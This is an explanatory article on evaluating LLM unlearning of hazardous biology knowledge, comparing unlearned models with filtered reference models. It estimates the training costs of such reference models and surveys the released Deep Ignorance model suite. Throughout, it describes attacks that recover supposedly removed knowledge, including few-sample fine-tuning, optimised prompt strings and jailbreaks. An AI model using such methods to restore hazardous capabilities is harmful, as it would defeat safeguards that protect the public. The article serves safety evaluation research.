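# Reference models trained without hazardous knowledge: what they cost and what small ones can show

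## What a reference model is for

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The predictions depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which range from tens of millions in a small research model to hundreds of billions or more in a large commercial one. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable.

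Researchers measure the error with the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the N tokens of a text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of about 2.30. Researchers can compute the loss for each subject separately, so a high loss on medical articles and a low loss on everything else suggests a model has learned little medicine. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to make it follow instructions or to teach it a specialty.

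Pretraining text is too large for anyone to read through, and it includes material that developers, regulators or rights holders would rather a model did not know, from private details to methods relevant to biological weapons. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that nobody can simply delete a fact from the network, because it is not stored separately and the parameters that encode it also encode much else. Unlearning is the attempt to remove certain knowledge (the forget domain) from a trained model while keeping the knowledge that should stay (the retain domain). One family of methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the forget domain. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the network's internal activity whenever it processes text from the forget domain.

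### Why a low test score does not settle the matter

Researchers usually check unlearning with a test, which for hazardous biology is often WMDP-Bio. This public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge serves as a harmless stand-in for biothreat knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, recount an experiment in which the unlearning method RMU lowered a model's score from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to chance. Fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set then raised the score back to 62.4%. Five samples of permitted text can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

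Unlearning methods also differ in ways that low scores don't show. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) found in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that unlearned models with almost the same low score differed widely under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Whether knowledge is hidden or removed matters most when outsiders can obtain a model's parameters, because they can then fine-tune the model as they like.

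An evaluator who attacks an unlearned model as hard as possible can't count every correct answer it then gives as hidden knowledge, because the model may have learned some of them from the attack. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the test existed, on some of the test's questions about invented authors. Its accuracy rose on the questions they had held back, though it could not have known anything about these authors beforehand. The model had evidently picked up patterns that the questions shared.

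Even a prompt can contain test answers. An earlier attack had used an optimised string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio. Feng and colleagues calculated that encoding this many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, at two bits for each four-way choice, and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. They then overfitted a copy of another model to the test and optimised a string against that copy. The string raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can supply information, but whether the earlier attack did so remains open.

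In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) identified "the lack of a reliable baseline for comparison" as the underlying problem with tests that count fine-tuning steps. The number of steps a model needs to recover its old accuracy doesn't by itself show whether the model had the knowledge all along.

Their own solution needs no second model. They take a set of facts that nobody could guess from one another, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the rest. Because the first part gives no clue to the rest, any recovery there must come from knowledge still in the parameters. Fine-tuning restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method they tried on facts learned in pretraining. The approach takes little compute and is convincing where it applies. But it needs facts that are independent of each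 other, and much of what makes a domain hazardous is skill and connected understanding. It also relies on an assumption about a model never trained on any of the facts, namely that training it on the first part would not help it with the rest.

### The reference model and the matched pair

A reference model is pretrained on data from which the target knowledge was filtered, and it is the standard for real absence of that knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give the usual formal definition in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Let D be the training data, D_f the part to forget, D_r the remainder and A the training procedure. The original model is A(D) and the reference is A(D_r). Because training involves chance, two runs of A on the same data end with different parameters. Exact unlearning therefore requires unlearned models to have the same probability distribution as retrained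 ones, which is a much stronger condition than agreement on a finite set of prompts. If an evaluator has only one reference model, a small gap between it and an unlearned model may be due to chance.

Researchers use different names for the filtered model. Feng and colleagues call it the "retain model". Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call it the "oracle" and use "reference model" for the unfiltered one, the reverse of the usage here.

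Nobody has an exact list of the documents containing hazardous knowledge that belong in D_f, so a filter has to find them, and the reference model lacks only what the filter caught. Even small remnants can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in them. A reference model trained on leakily filtered data is therefore too lenient a standard for judging whether another model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

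A reference model is most useful in a matched pair with an unfiltered model. The two share architecture, token count and recipe, so the filtered data are the only intended difference between them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models with 6.9 billion parameters, using a filter meant to remove biothreat-related text. Filtering shrinks the data, and a model trained on fewer tokens tends to be worse at everything. They therefore trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

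Rathi and Radford did the same kind of thing with smaller models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They could not train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities, so they filtered medicine out of the training data and tried to keep biology. Medicine served as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for hazardous knowledge in an experiment.

Within a pair, the gap between the two models on the forget domain is the effect of the filtered text, and any gap on the retain domain is damage from filtering. An unlearned model can then be compared with both. Ideally it is made from the unfiltered model, so that all three have the same size and training history up to the intervention.

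### Starting knowledge and relearning speed

Researchers can compare the unlearned model with the reference model in two ways. The first is to test how well each does on the forget domain before any further training. The unlearned model should match the reference model's score, which may not be the lowest possible score. A model trained without any virology will still get some virology questions right, from general science or from the wording of the questions. An unlearned model therefore misses the target if it refuses every question or scores below chance, as well as if it scores too high.

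The other comparison measures how quickly the models relearn. An evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model and the reference model on the same text from the forget domain, with the same settings, and records how many tokens, or how much compute, each needs to reach the unfiltered model's level. Xu and colleagues require that any such test treat the reference model exactly as it treats the unlearned model. This also addresses the worry that the fine-tuning itself teaches the forgotten material, because it teaches both models.

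Comparing what models know at the start can give a different result from comparing how quickly they learn. In a hypothetical example, an unfiltered model scores 60% on a four-choice test and the reference model scores 31%. A developer applies unlearning to the unfiltered model, and its score also falls to 31%, so it matches the reference model on starting knowledge. An evaluator then fine-tunes both low-scoring models on the same biology papers. The reference model needs 200 million tokens to reach 60%, but the unlearned model needs only 2 million. That is far too few to teach the subject to a model that lacks it, so the unlearned model must have kept most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Without the reference model, the evaluator couldn't tell whether 2 million tokens was a small number.

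Lee and colleagues produced a real case of this with small models. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another of the same design on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were practically indistinguishable from those of the English-only model on text in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster than the other learned it, so the two had quite different parameters despite their matching behaviour. A freshly initialised network trained on the same outputs as the bilingual model had been learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

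The same split appears in larger models with a more realistic target. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models treated with circuit breaking, a method that reroutes a network's internal activity on harmful text. Both kinds did similarly well on the initial tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores.

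Fast relearning is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because some methods aim specifically to make fine-tuning slow or difficult, as Deeb and Roger note. A different learning rate may get around this, so Lee and colleagues ran their attacks at several learning rates and judged each model by the run in which it relearned fastest.

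### The dispute over feasibility

Many researchers accept the retrained model as the right standard but do without it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but "computationally prohibitive for modern LLMs". In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge it "computationally infeasible in most cases". Shankar and colleagues say much the same of modern models in general, and Xu and colleagues call it "often infeasible". Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *The Erasure Illusion* that evaluation would be trivial with an exactly retrained model, but they leave that measure out of their experiments because of the cost.

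Training a reference model may be called "infeasible" because of the cost of compute or because researchers lack access to the training data. Diamant and colleagues put the cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. *FIT to Forget* (2026) points out that the original training corpus is unavailable, and an outside researcher cannot filter data that a developer has never released. A developer that holds its own data faces only the cost of compute.

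The claim is also much stronger for the largest models than for those in most of these experiments. Jia and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several of nearly that size from scratch. A research group with substantial computing resources can therefore train a matched pair at that scale. But O'Brien and colleagues' models were not meant to compete with the best of their size, so their work does not show that anyone could cheaply retrain a leading 8-billion-parameter model.

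The most direct reply to the surveys came in June 2026 from Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for cases in which someone specifies exactly which data to forget and the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They think making a model refuse questions or score badly on WMDP is a different aim and should have a different name. They grant that retraining a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is often infeasible. But they argue that the difficulty of checking a claim does not change its meaning, and that researchers who cannot run the check should either state and justify a proxy baseline or make a weaker claim. The proxies they accept include a retraining study at smaller scale and the strongest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model)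 from before the unwanted data entered training.

They also consider whether a retrained model is the right standard, since it may still answer the forbidden questions if the same information survives elsewhere in the data. They argue that this is the correct result, because the aim was to remove the influence of particular data. That is persuasive for a deletion request but much less so for hazardous knowledge, because an unlearned model could match its reference exactly and still be dangerous if the filter behind the reference missed enough. In that case, the reference has to be tested and shown to lack the hazardous knowledge before it can serve as a standard.

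Yoon and colleagues seem plainly right about how claims should be worded, but it is harder to decide which proxies deserve trust. TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, needs only fine-tuning to produce its proxy. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about the authors, then obtain the comparison model by repeating the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten. Yet Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on facts from fine-tuning overstate how well unlearning holds up, compared with tests on facts from pretraining. Pretraining a small reference model avoids that bias but introduces a difference in scale, and Yoon and colleagues give no rule for how small is too small. Anyone building such a comparison, or judging a claim that rests on one, therefore needs to know what a reference model of a given size costs and whether a smaller, cheaper one can replace it.

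## Estimating the cost of a reference run

A model's size and the amount of text it is trained on determine roughly how many floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, training will take. Dividing that number by the speed of the chips gives the hours of chip time, and multiplying those hours by the hourly price gives an estimate of the training cost.

### Counting the operations

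Let P be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The usual approximation for the compute C is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

To predict a token, the network multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter per token, so the forward pass, in which the network makes its predictions, takes about 2PD operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change. At every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and it uses the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4PD and the total is about 6PD.

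D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. A filtered model that trains on part of its data twice to match its twin's token count therefore costs the same as the twin. For any run whose settings are public, D is the batch size in tokens times the number of training steps. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so P should include only the parameters that a token uses.

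The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained make a good worked example, because they published nearly every number the calculation needs. The exact parameter count is 6.86 billion. Each batch held 4,194,304 tokens, and 131,130 steps of that size come to 550 billion tokens. The formula gives

6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.26 × 10²² FLOPs

O'Brien and colleagues found that their runs actually used about 8.32PD, or 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 39% more than the formula gives. The main reason is activation checkpointing, which saves memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results (activations) that the backward pass needs later. To avoid storing them all, the software discards most of them and recomputes them when the backward pass reaches them. This amounts to a second forward pass, which brings the total to about 8PD. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the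 remaining 0.32PD to "other contributing factors". The largest of these is probably attention, the part of the network that compares each token with earlier ones, because 6PD leaves out those comparisons.

The paper's appendix gives 2PD for the backward pass. This is a slip, because 2PD forward and 2PD backward would total 4PD, but the appendix uses a total of 6PD.

The higher multiplier gives the bill, because a customer pays for every hour the chips run, including the hours they spend repeating work. For comparing models or plotting a result against training compute, the right figure is 6PD, which leaves the repeated work out. That work does not change the trained model, and a group with more memory per chip could avoid it. Counting it could make two identical models appear to differ by 39% in compute.

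### From operations to dollars

O'Brien and colleagues trained on H100s, a type of data-centre chip (GPU) that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Averaged over all their runs, each chip performed 558 trillion FLOPs per second. The chip time for one run is therefore

3.14 × 10²² ÷ (558 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 15,632 GPU-hours

This takes about five days on their cluster of 128 chips. At $4 per GPU-hour, a cautious price for late 2026, one run costs about $63,000.

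Such estimates most easily go wrong on chip speed. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOPs per second at the usual numerical precision, but no training run reaches it. O'Brien and colleagues ran at 56% of the peak, so a budget that assumed peak speed would have been little more than half the real cost. They also cite an engineering handbook that puts the highest speed achievable in practice at 794.5 trillion, which would make their efficiency 70%.

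Mixing the two ways of counting causes a subtler error. The speed of 558 trillion FLOPs per second includes the repeated forward pass, so it should be used with 8.32PD. Dividing 6PD by the same speed gives about 11,300 GPU-hours, which is 28% too low. An estimate that starts from 6PD should use the rate of useful work, 558 × 6 ÷ 8.32, or about 402 trillion FLOPs per second. That rate is 41% of the peak and again gives 15,632 GPU-hours. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the standard measure of training efficiency, normally counts only useful work. O'Brien and colleagues call their 56% MFU, but the figure comparable with other groups' MFU is 41%.

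Most published estimates start from 6PD. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the equation

cost = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They estimated what two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had spent on training. For pretraining they assumed an MFU of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Their MFU range is low partly because they assumed H800 chips, which have the peak speed of an H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. With these assumptions, the run of O'Brien and colleagues would cost $27,000 to $127,000. A group can't expect a much narrower estimate until it has measured its own efficiency. A test run of about an hour on the actual cluster costs very little and narrows the range considerably.

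The rental price is the other uncertain number, and it has changed a lot. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals from specialist GPU providers stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so it is probably closer to what a customer would pay for a week-long run on 128 chips, while the advertised rate is closer to the price of a few chips at short notice. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $2.95 by 28 November.

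At $2.95 an hour, the 15,632 GPU-hours cost about $46,000. An organisation that owns its chips pays less. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* models rates of $1.17 to $1.78 an hour depending on the type of operator, at which the same run would cost between $18,000 and $28,000. Prices could also fall soon, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips. GPU-hours are therefore a better unit than dollars for an estimate that has to stay useful for more than a few months.

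### What the filter adds

A reference run also has to pay for the filter. O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, then passed the documents containing at least two of them to a classifier, a small neural network that estimates whether a text belongs to the forget domain. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, to help prepare the classifier's training data. Their most expensive version applied both stages to all the data, and it needed the following compute:

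| Job | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic training examples with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10²⁰ |
| Distilling Llama 3.3 70B's judgements into training labels | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ |
| Filtering the 500 billion pretraining tokens | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ |
| Filtering the 50 billion annealing tokens | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ |

The total is 0.83% of the compute for one training run. In a version that took 0.61%, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist on the pretraining data and kept the classifier for annealing, the short final stage on selected data. Neither figure includes the blocklist search, which runs on ordinary processors.

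These percentages understate the chip time the filter used. O'Brien and colleagues also report that the complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU-hours for a training run, and costs about $8,500 at $2.95 an hour. At the speed the chips reached in pretraining, the classifier's work on the documents would have taken fewer than 40 GPU-hours. The chips were probably idle much of the time, waiting for the keyword search or for data to load, and a small classifier also uses a large chip inefficiently. A group that pays by the hour can save most of this money by running the keyword search on cheap machines first and renting GPUs only for the documents that remain.

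The overhead also depends heavily on the size of the model. Preparing the classifier took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, regardless of which model uses it, and the compute for filtering scales with the number of tokens, not the number of parameters. For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same pipeline would need less than 0.04% of the training compute. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it would need about one and a half times as much compute as the training. That is only a few hundred dollars of chip time, but a budget for small reference models that allows 1% for filtering would underestimate the filtering compute by two orders of magnitude. Reusing an existing classifier or filtered dataset would avoid most of the expense, if one exists for the right domain.

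### Branching from a shared base

A project that needs several filtered models doesn't have to train each from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. Running a new annealing stage from an existing base model takes one eleventh of the compute of a full run, or about 1,420 GPU-hours ($4,200 at $2.95 per GPU-hour).

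Their released models include four bases, which differ in how strictly the pretraining data were filtered, and eight annealed models made from those bases. Training them all took 4 × 500 + 8 × 50 = 2,400 billion tokens. Training the eight annealed models separately from scratch would have taken 4,400 billion, so sharing bases saved 45% of the compute. The saving approaches ten elevenths only when many variants share one base, because the base still has to be trained once.

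Branching can't turn an ordinary model into a reference model. A base trained on 500 billion unfiltered tokens has already been exposed to whatever hazardous text they contained, and a filtered annealing stage doesn't undo that exposure. Annealing an unfiltered base with and without the target documents shows only what those documents add at the end of training. This can be a useful experiment, particularly when most of the specialised material arrives in that stage, but the filtered branch can't serve as a standard for real absence of the knowledge unless the base is filtered too.

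Branches from one base also share the effects of chance in its training. If the base happens to be slightly worse at biology than another run on the same data would have been, every branch starts with that disadvantage. Agreement among eight branches is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent runs.

### Costs from one billion parameters to the frontier

The same arithmetic gives costs for other model sizes. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so D ≈ 20P and the formula becomes C ≈ 120P². A model ten times as large therefore costs about a hundred times as much to train.

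The table below estimates compute as 6PD and assumes H100s with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOPs per second, at $2.95 per GPU-hour. The lower cost assumes an MFU of 41%, as in O'Brien and colleagues' run, and the higher cost assumes 15%, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu use. Each row includes only the cost of one pretraining run.

| Model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | GPU-hours at 41% MFU | Cost at 41% MFU | Cost at 15% MFU |
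|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, compute-optimal | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $240 | $660 |
| 1.8B, compute-optimal | 36 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 270 | $790 | $2,100 |
| 5B, compute-optimal | 100 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,100 | $17,000 |
| 6.9B, as in the worked example | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,600 | $46,000 | $125,000 |
| 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 million | $13 million | $35 million |
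| Frontier model | undisclosed | 10²⁶ or more | 69 million or more | $200 million or more | $550 million or more |

The cost rises steeply between 5 billion and 6.9 billion parameters mainly because the larger model, though it has only 37% more parameters, was trained on 80 tokens per parameter, four times the compute-optimal number. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table was trained on more than 200. Developers train well past the compute-optimal point because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run afterwards, and a reference model meant to match such a product needs the same extra training. A compute-optimal run at 70 billion parameters would cost only about $1.2 million at the higher efficiency, but the resulting model would not form a matched pair with one trained on ten times as much text.

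Time becomes a constraint before money does for some groups. On 128 chips, the 70-billion-parameter run would take nearly four years. Finishing it in about six weeks would require about 4,000 chips, connected closely enough to work on a single model. A group may be unable to rent a cluster of that size for six weeks, even if single chips have a listed price. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU.

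The frontier row is the least certain. Leading developers no longer publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders must estimate compute from indirect evidence. The research group Epoch AI maintains a database of such estimates, in which the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOPs is Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated earlier trends and expected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is thus no longer exceptional, and the largest runs of late 2026 are probably well above it.

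Independent cost estimates are of the same order of magnitude as the table's. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time, up to July 2026. The record is now hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Those figures spread the hardware's purchase price over its life and add energy, whereas the table uses rental prices. Denain and Wu estimate that about $500 million of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The row is best read as an order of magnitude, because a frontier developer would not rent H100s for its next model and newer chips should do the same work for less.

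The range of costs in this table matters more to the dispute over whether retraining is feasible than any single row. One compute-optimal run at 1.8 billion parameters, the size of the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, costs less than many laptops, while a frontier run costs at least a hundred thousand times as much.

### Costs that the estimate leaves out

One training run is rarely enough. A matched pair also requires an unfiltered twin, which doubles the cost unless a suitable unfiltered model already exists with a known recipe and available data. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, two runs and one pass of the filter cost about $101,000 at $2.95 an hour.

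A small gap between the two models may be due to chance. The direct way to check is to train each model several times with different seeds, the numbers that set the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Three seeds per model raise the cost at 6.9 billion parameters to about $285,000, which few groups will pay. A cheaper plan is to measure the variation between seeds at 1 or 2 billion parameters, where six runs cost a few thousand dollars, and train only one pair at the larger size. The variation may differ between the two sizes, so this gives only a rough estimate of the noise at the larger one.

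The cost of a project also includes failed runs and the experiments needed before the main run can start. Figures from O'Brien and colleagues allow a rough estimate of these extra costs. All their pretraining ran under a compute contract of $476,000, more than seven times the $63,000 for a single run at $4 per GPU-hour. The 2,400 billion tokens used to train their released models would take about 68,000 GPU-hours, or $273,000 at that price. If they paid about $4 per GPU-hour, the remaining $200,000 or so went to unreleased runs, idle time and other overheads; if they paid more, the remainder was smaller. Either way, the budget for a single run will not cover a study like theirs.

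Companies that develop new models spend far more on other development work than on the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For recent twelve-month periods, they put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Taken literally, these shares would mean multiplying the price of a run by four to ten.

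That would be too pessimistic for most reference models. Much of the companies' spending goes towards discovering a better recipe, whereas a reference run should copy an existing recipe exactly, since any improvement would spoil the match. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower who knows what works could replicate a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. Their figures are also uncertain, because they cover three companies and have wide error bars. O'Brien and colleagues offer a more relevant comparison for an outside group. They used an existing architecture and still spent perhaps 1.7 times what their released models required. A developer retraining its own model on filtered data, with working code and a tested recipe, could reasonably expect a lower multiple.

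Post-training adds to the cost. Most models in use have had instruction tuning and usually reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the unlearned model has had this training, the reference model needs it too, or the evaluator can't tell a lack of knowledge from an inability to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues avoided formal instruction tuning by including instruction data in the annealing stage and testing only single questions, but this would not work for a test that requires a fluent assistant or an agent. Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation than pretraining, because much of the time is spent generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of at most 20% for reinforcement learning and up to 35% for pretraining.

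Post-training data need filtering as well. A reference model that learned no virology in pretraining could learn some from a large set of instruction examples, which would make it a weaker standard than intended. There is little post-training text compared with pretraining text, so running the filter on it costs almost nothing.

Each evaluation test costs little, but there are many of them. In their longest attacks, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. By the 6PD formula, this takes roughly 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute, or about nine GPU-hours at the same efficiency. They repeated the attack four times for each model. Even a hundred such attacks, enough to try several learning rates on several models, would add about 5% to the cost of one pretraining run. Small batches and frequent pauses for testing make fine-tuning less efficient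 than pretraining, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher.

The $476,000 excludes this evaluation because the contract covered only pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and ran the fine-tuning attacks on Isambard, a British computing cluster. Salaries are a further cost. For a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, they will be nearly all of the total, since the chip time for both models costs less than a day of a researcher's work.

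## Using filtered models that others have released

Training a matched pair at 6.9 billion parameters costs about $101,000, while downloading one costs almost nothing. But few developers release both models in a pair. Probably the most complete public release is Deep Ignorance, the suite of models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for the experiments described above. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, produced it with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and hosts it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

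### What the Deep Ignorance suite contains

The suite has 18 models, all with 6.9 billion parameters and the architecture of Pythia, an older EleutherAI series. EleutherAI's page *deep ignorance unfiltered* lists them all. Four are base models without annealing. Six are annealed, one without filtering and five with different combinations of filters. Six more are copies of annealed models with circuit breaking added. Three of these copies also had latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a network's internal activity to bring out unwanted answers and trains the network not to give them.

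The remaining two are filtered models that were also trained on deliberately false biology documents written by an AI model. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the false information would further suppress the real knowledge, but this training often raised the test scores instead.

The filters come in three strengths. The strong filter removes every document with at least two terms from the blocklist, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter sends those documents to the classifier and removes only the ones it flags, which came to 4.96% of annealing documents. The extra-weak filter works the same way but uses a higher score threshold (0.5 instead of 0.0105), so it removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

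The model names are easy to confuse. In the main part of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues use "Weak Filter" for a model with the strong filter in pretraining and the weak one in annealing, which is available for download as `deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal`. A different model, `deep-ignorance-e2e-weak-filter`, had the weak filter in both stages ("e2e" stands for end to end). "The weak-filter model" in a study could be either one.

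Most models come with intermediate checkpoints, 101 for each base model and 11 for each annealed one. If they are evenly spaced, there is one about every 5 billion tokens, which is enough to see roughly when a filtered and an unfiltered model begin to differ. The circuit-breaking models have no intermediate checkpoints.

O'Brien and colleagues also released both training mixes in unfiltered form, with about 410 million documents for pretraining and 89 million for annealing. As a precaution, they withheld the set of documents that the filters removed. A group that wants a filtered corpus for its own model has to run the filter itself, using the public code. The collection also includes an untrained network with the same architecture. This is a useful control for fine-tuning experiments because it shows how fast a model learns when it starts with no knowledge.

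### Scores before any fine-tuning

The original WMDP-Bio is a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. Removing these left 868 questions, the "robust" multiple-choice set. They also made a cloze version with 1,076 questions, which doesn't present the options together. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

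The general score below is the average of four tests: MMLU (school and professional subjects), PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Added afterwards | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
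| Extra weak | Extra weak | – | 38.02% | 29.37% | 55.83% |
| Weak | Weak | – | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Weak | Strong | – | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |
| Strong | Weak | – | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Strong | Strong | – | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| None | None | Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 54.11% |
| None | None | Circuit breaking and LAT | 27.42% | 24.44% | 56.43% |

With the strong filter in both stages, the cloze score falls to chance, but the multiple-choice score stays ten points above chance. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of that gap comes from hazardous text the filter missed.

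O'Brien and colleagues did rule out another explanation for the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, that filtering had removed multiple-choice questions and left the filtered models unused to the format. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap hardly changed.

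The number of questions limits how small a difference the test can detect. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.7 points on the robust set. For the difference between two models, it is about 2.3 points. The drop from 42.97% to 35.37% is more than three times that, and the drop on the cloze test is about six times its standard error. But the four stricter filter combinations are all within three points of each other on multiple choice, so there is no good reason to rank them from the table. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the error somewhat, but each variant was trained only once, so chance differences between training runs would remain.

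The filtered and unfiltered models have about the same general ability, though the average obscures differences between tests. The model with the strong filter in pretraining and the weak one in annealing appears to beat the unfiltered model by 1.8 points on average, but nearly all of that gap comes from LAMBADA, where it scores 54.05% and the unfiltered model scores 47.08%. LAMBADA scores are erratic throughout the suite. Annealing alone lowered the unfiltered model's score from 63.03% to 47.08%, and in another experiment O'Brien and colleagues report 51.87% for what seems to be the same annealed model. Anyone who uses the suite should therefore rerun every test on both models with the same software rather than copy one model's score from a table.

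The MMLU score is steadier, falling from 44.92% to 43.21% when the strong filter covers both stages. Some of this loss may be intended, because MMLU includes virology and three other biology subjects. Leaving out those four subjects gives a fairer measure of the retain domain.

### Which models to compare

For most questions about filtering or unlearning, the right pair is `deep-ignorance-unfiltered` and `deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter`. The second model had the strictest filtering and the lowest cloze score. If keeping ordinary knowledge matters more, the model with strong filtering in pretraining and weak filtering in annealing is a reasonable substitute for it. Its MMLU score is within 0.1 points of the unfiltered model's, but its cloze score is 2.3 points higher than the strictest model's.

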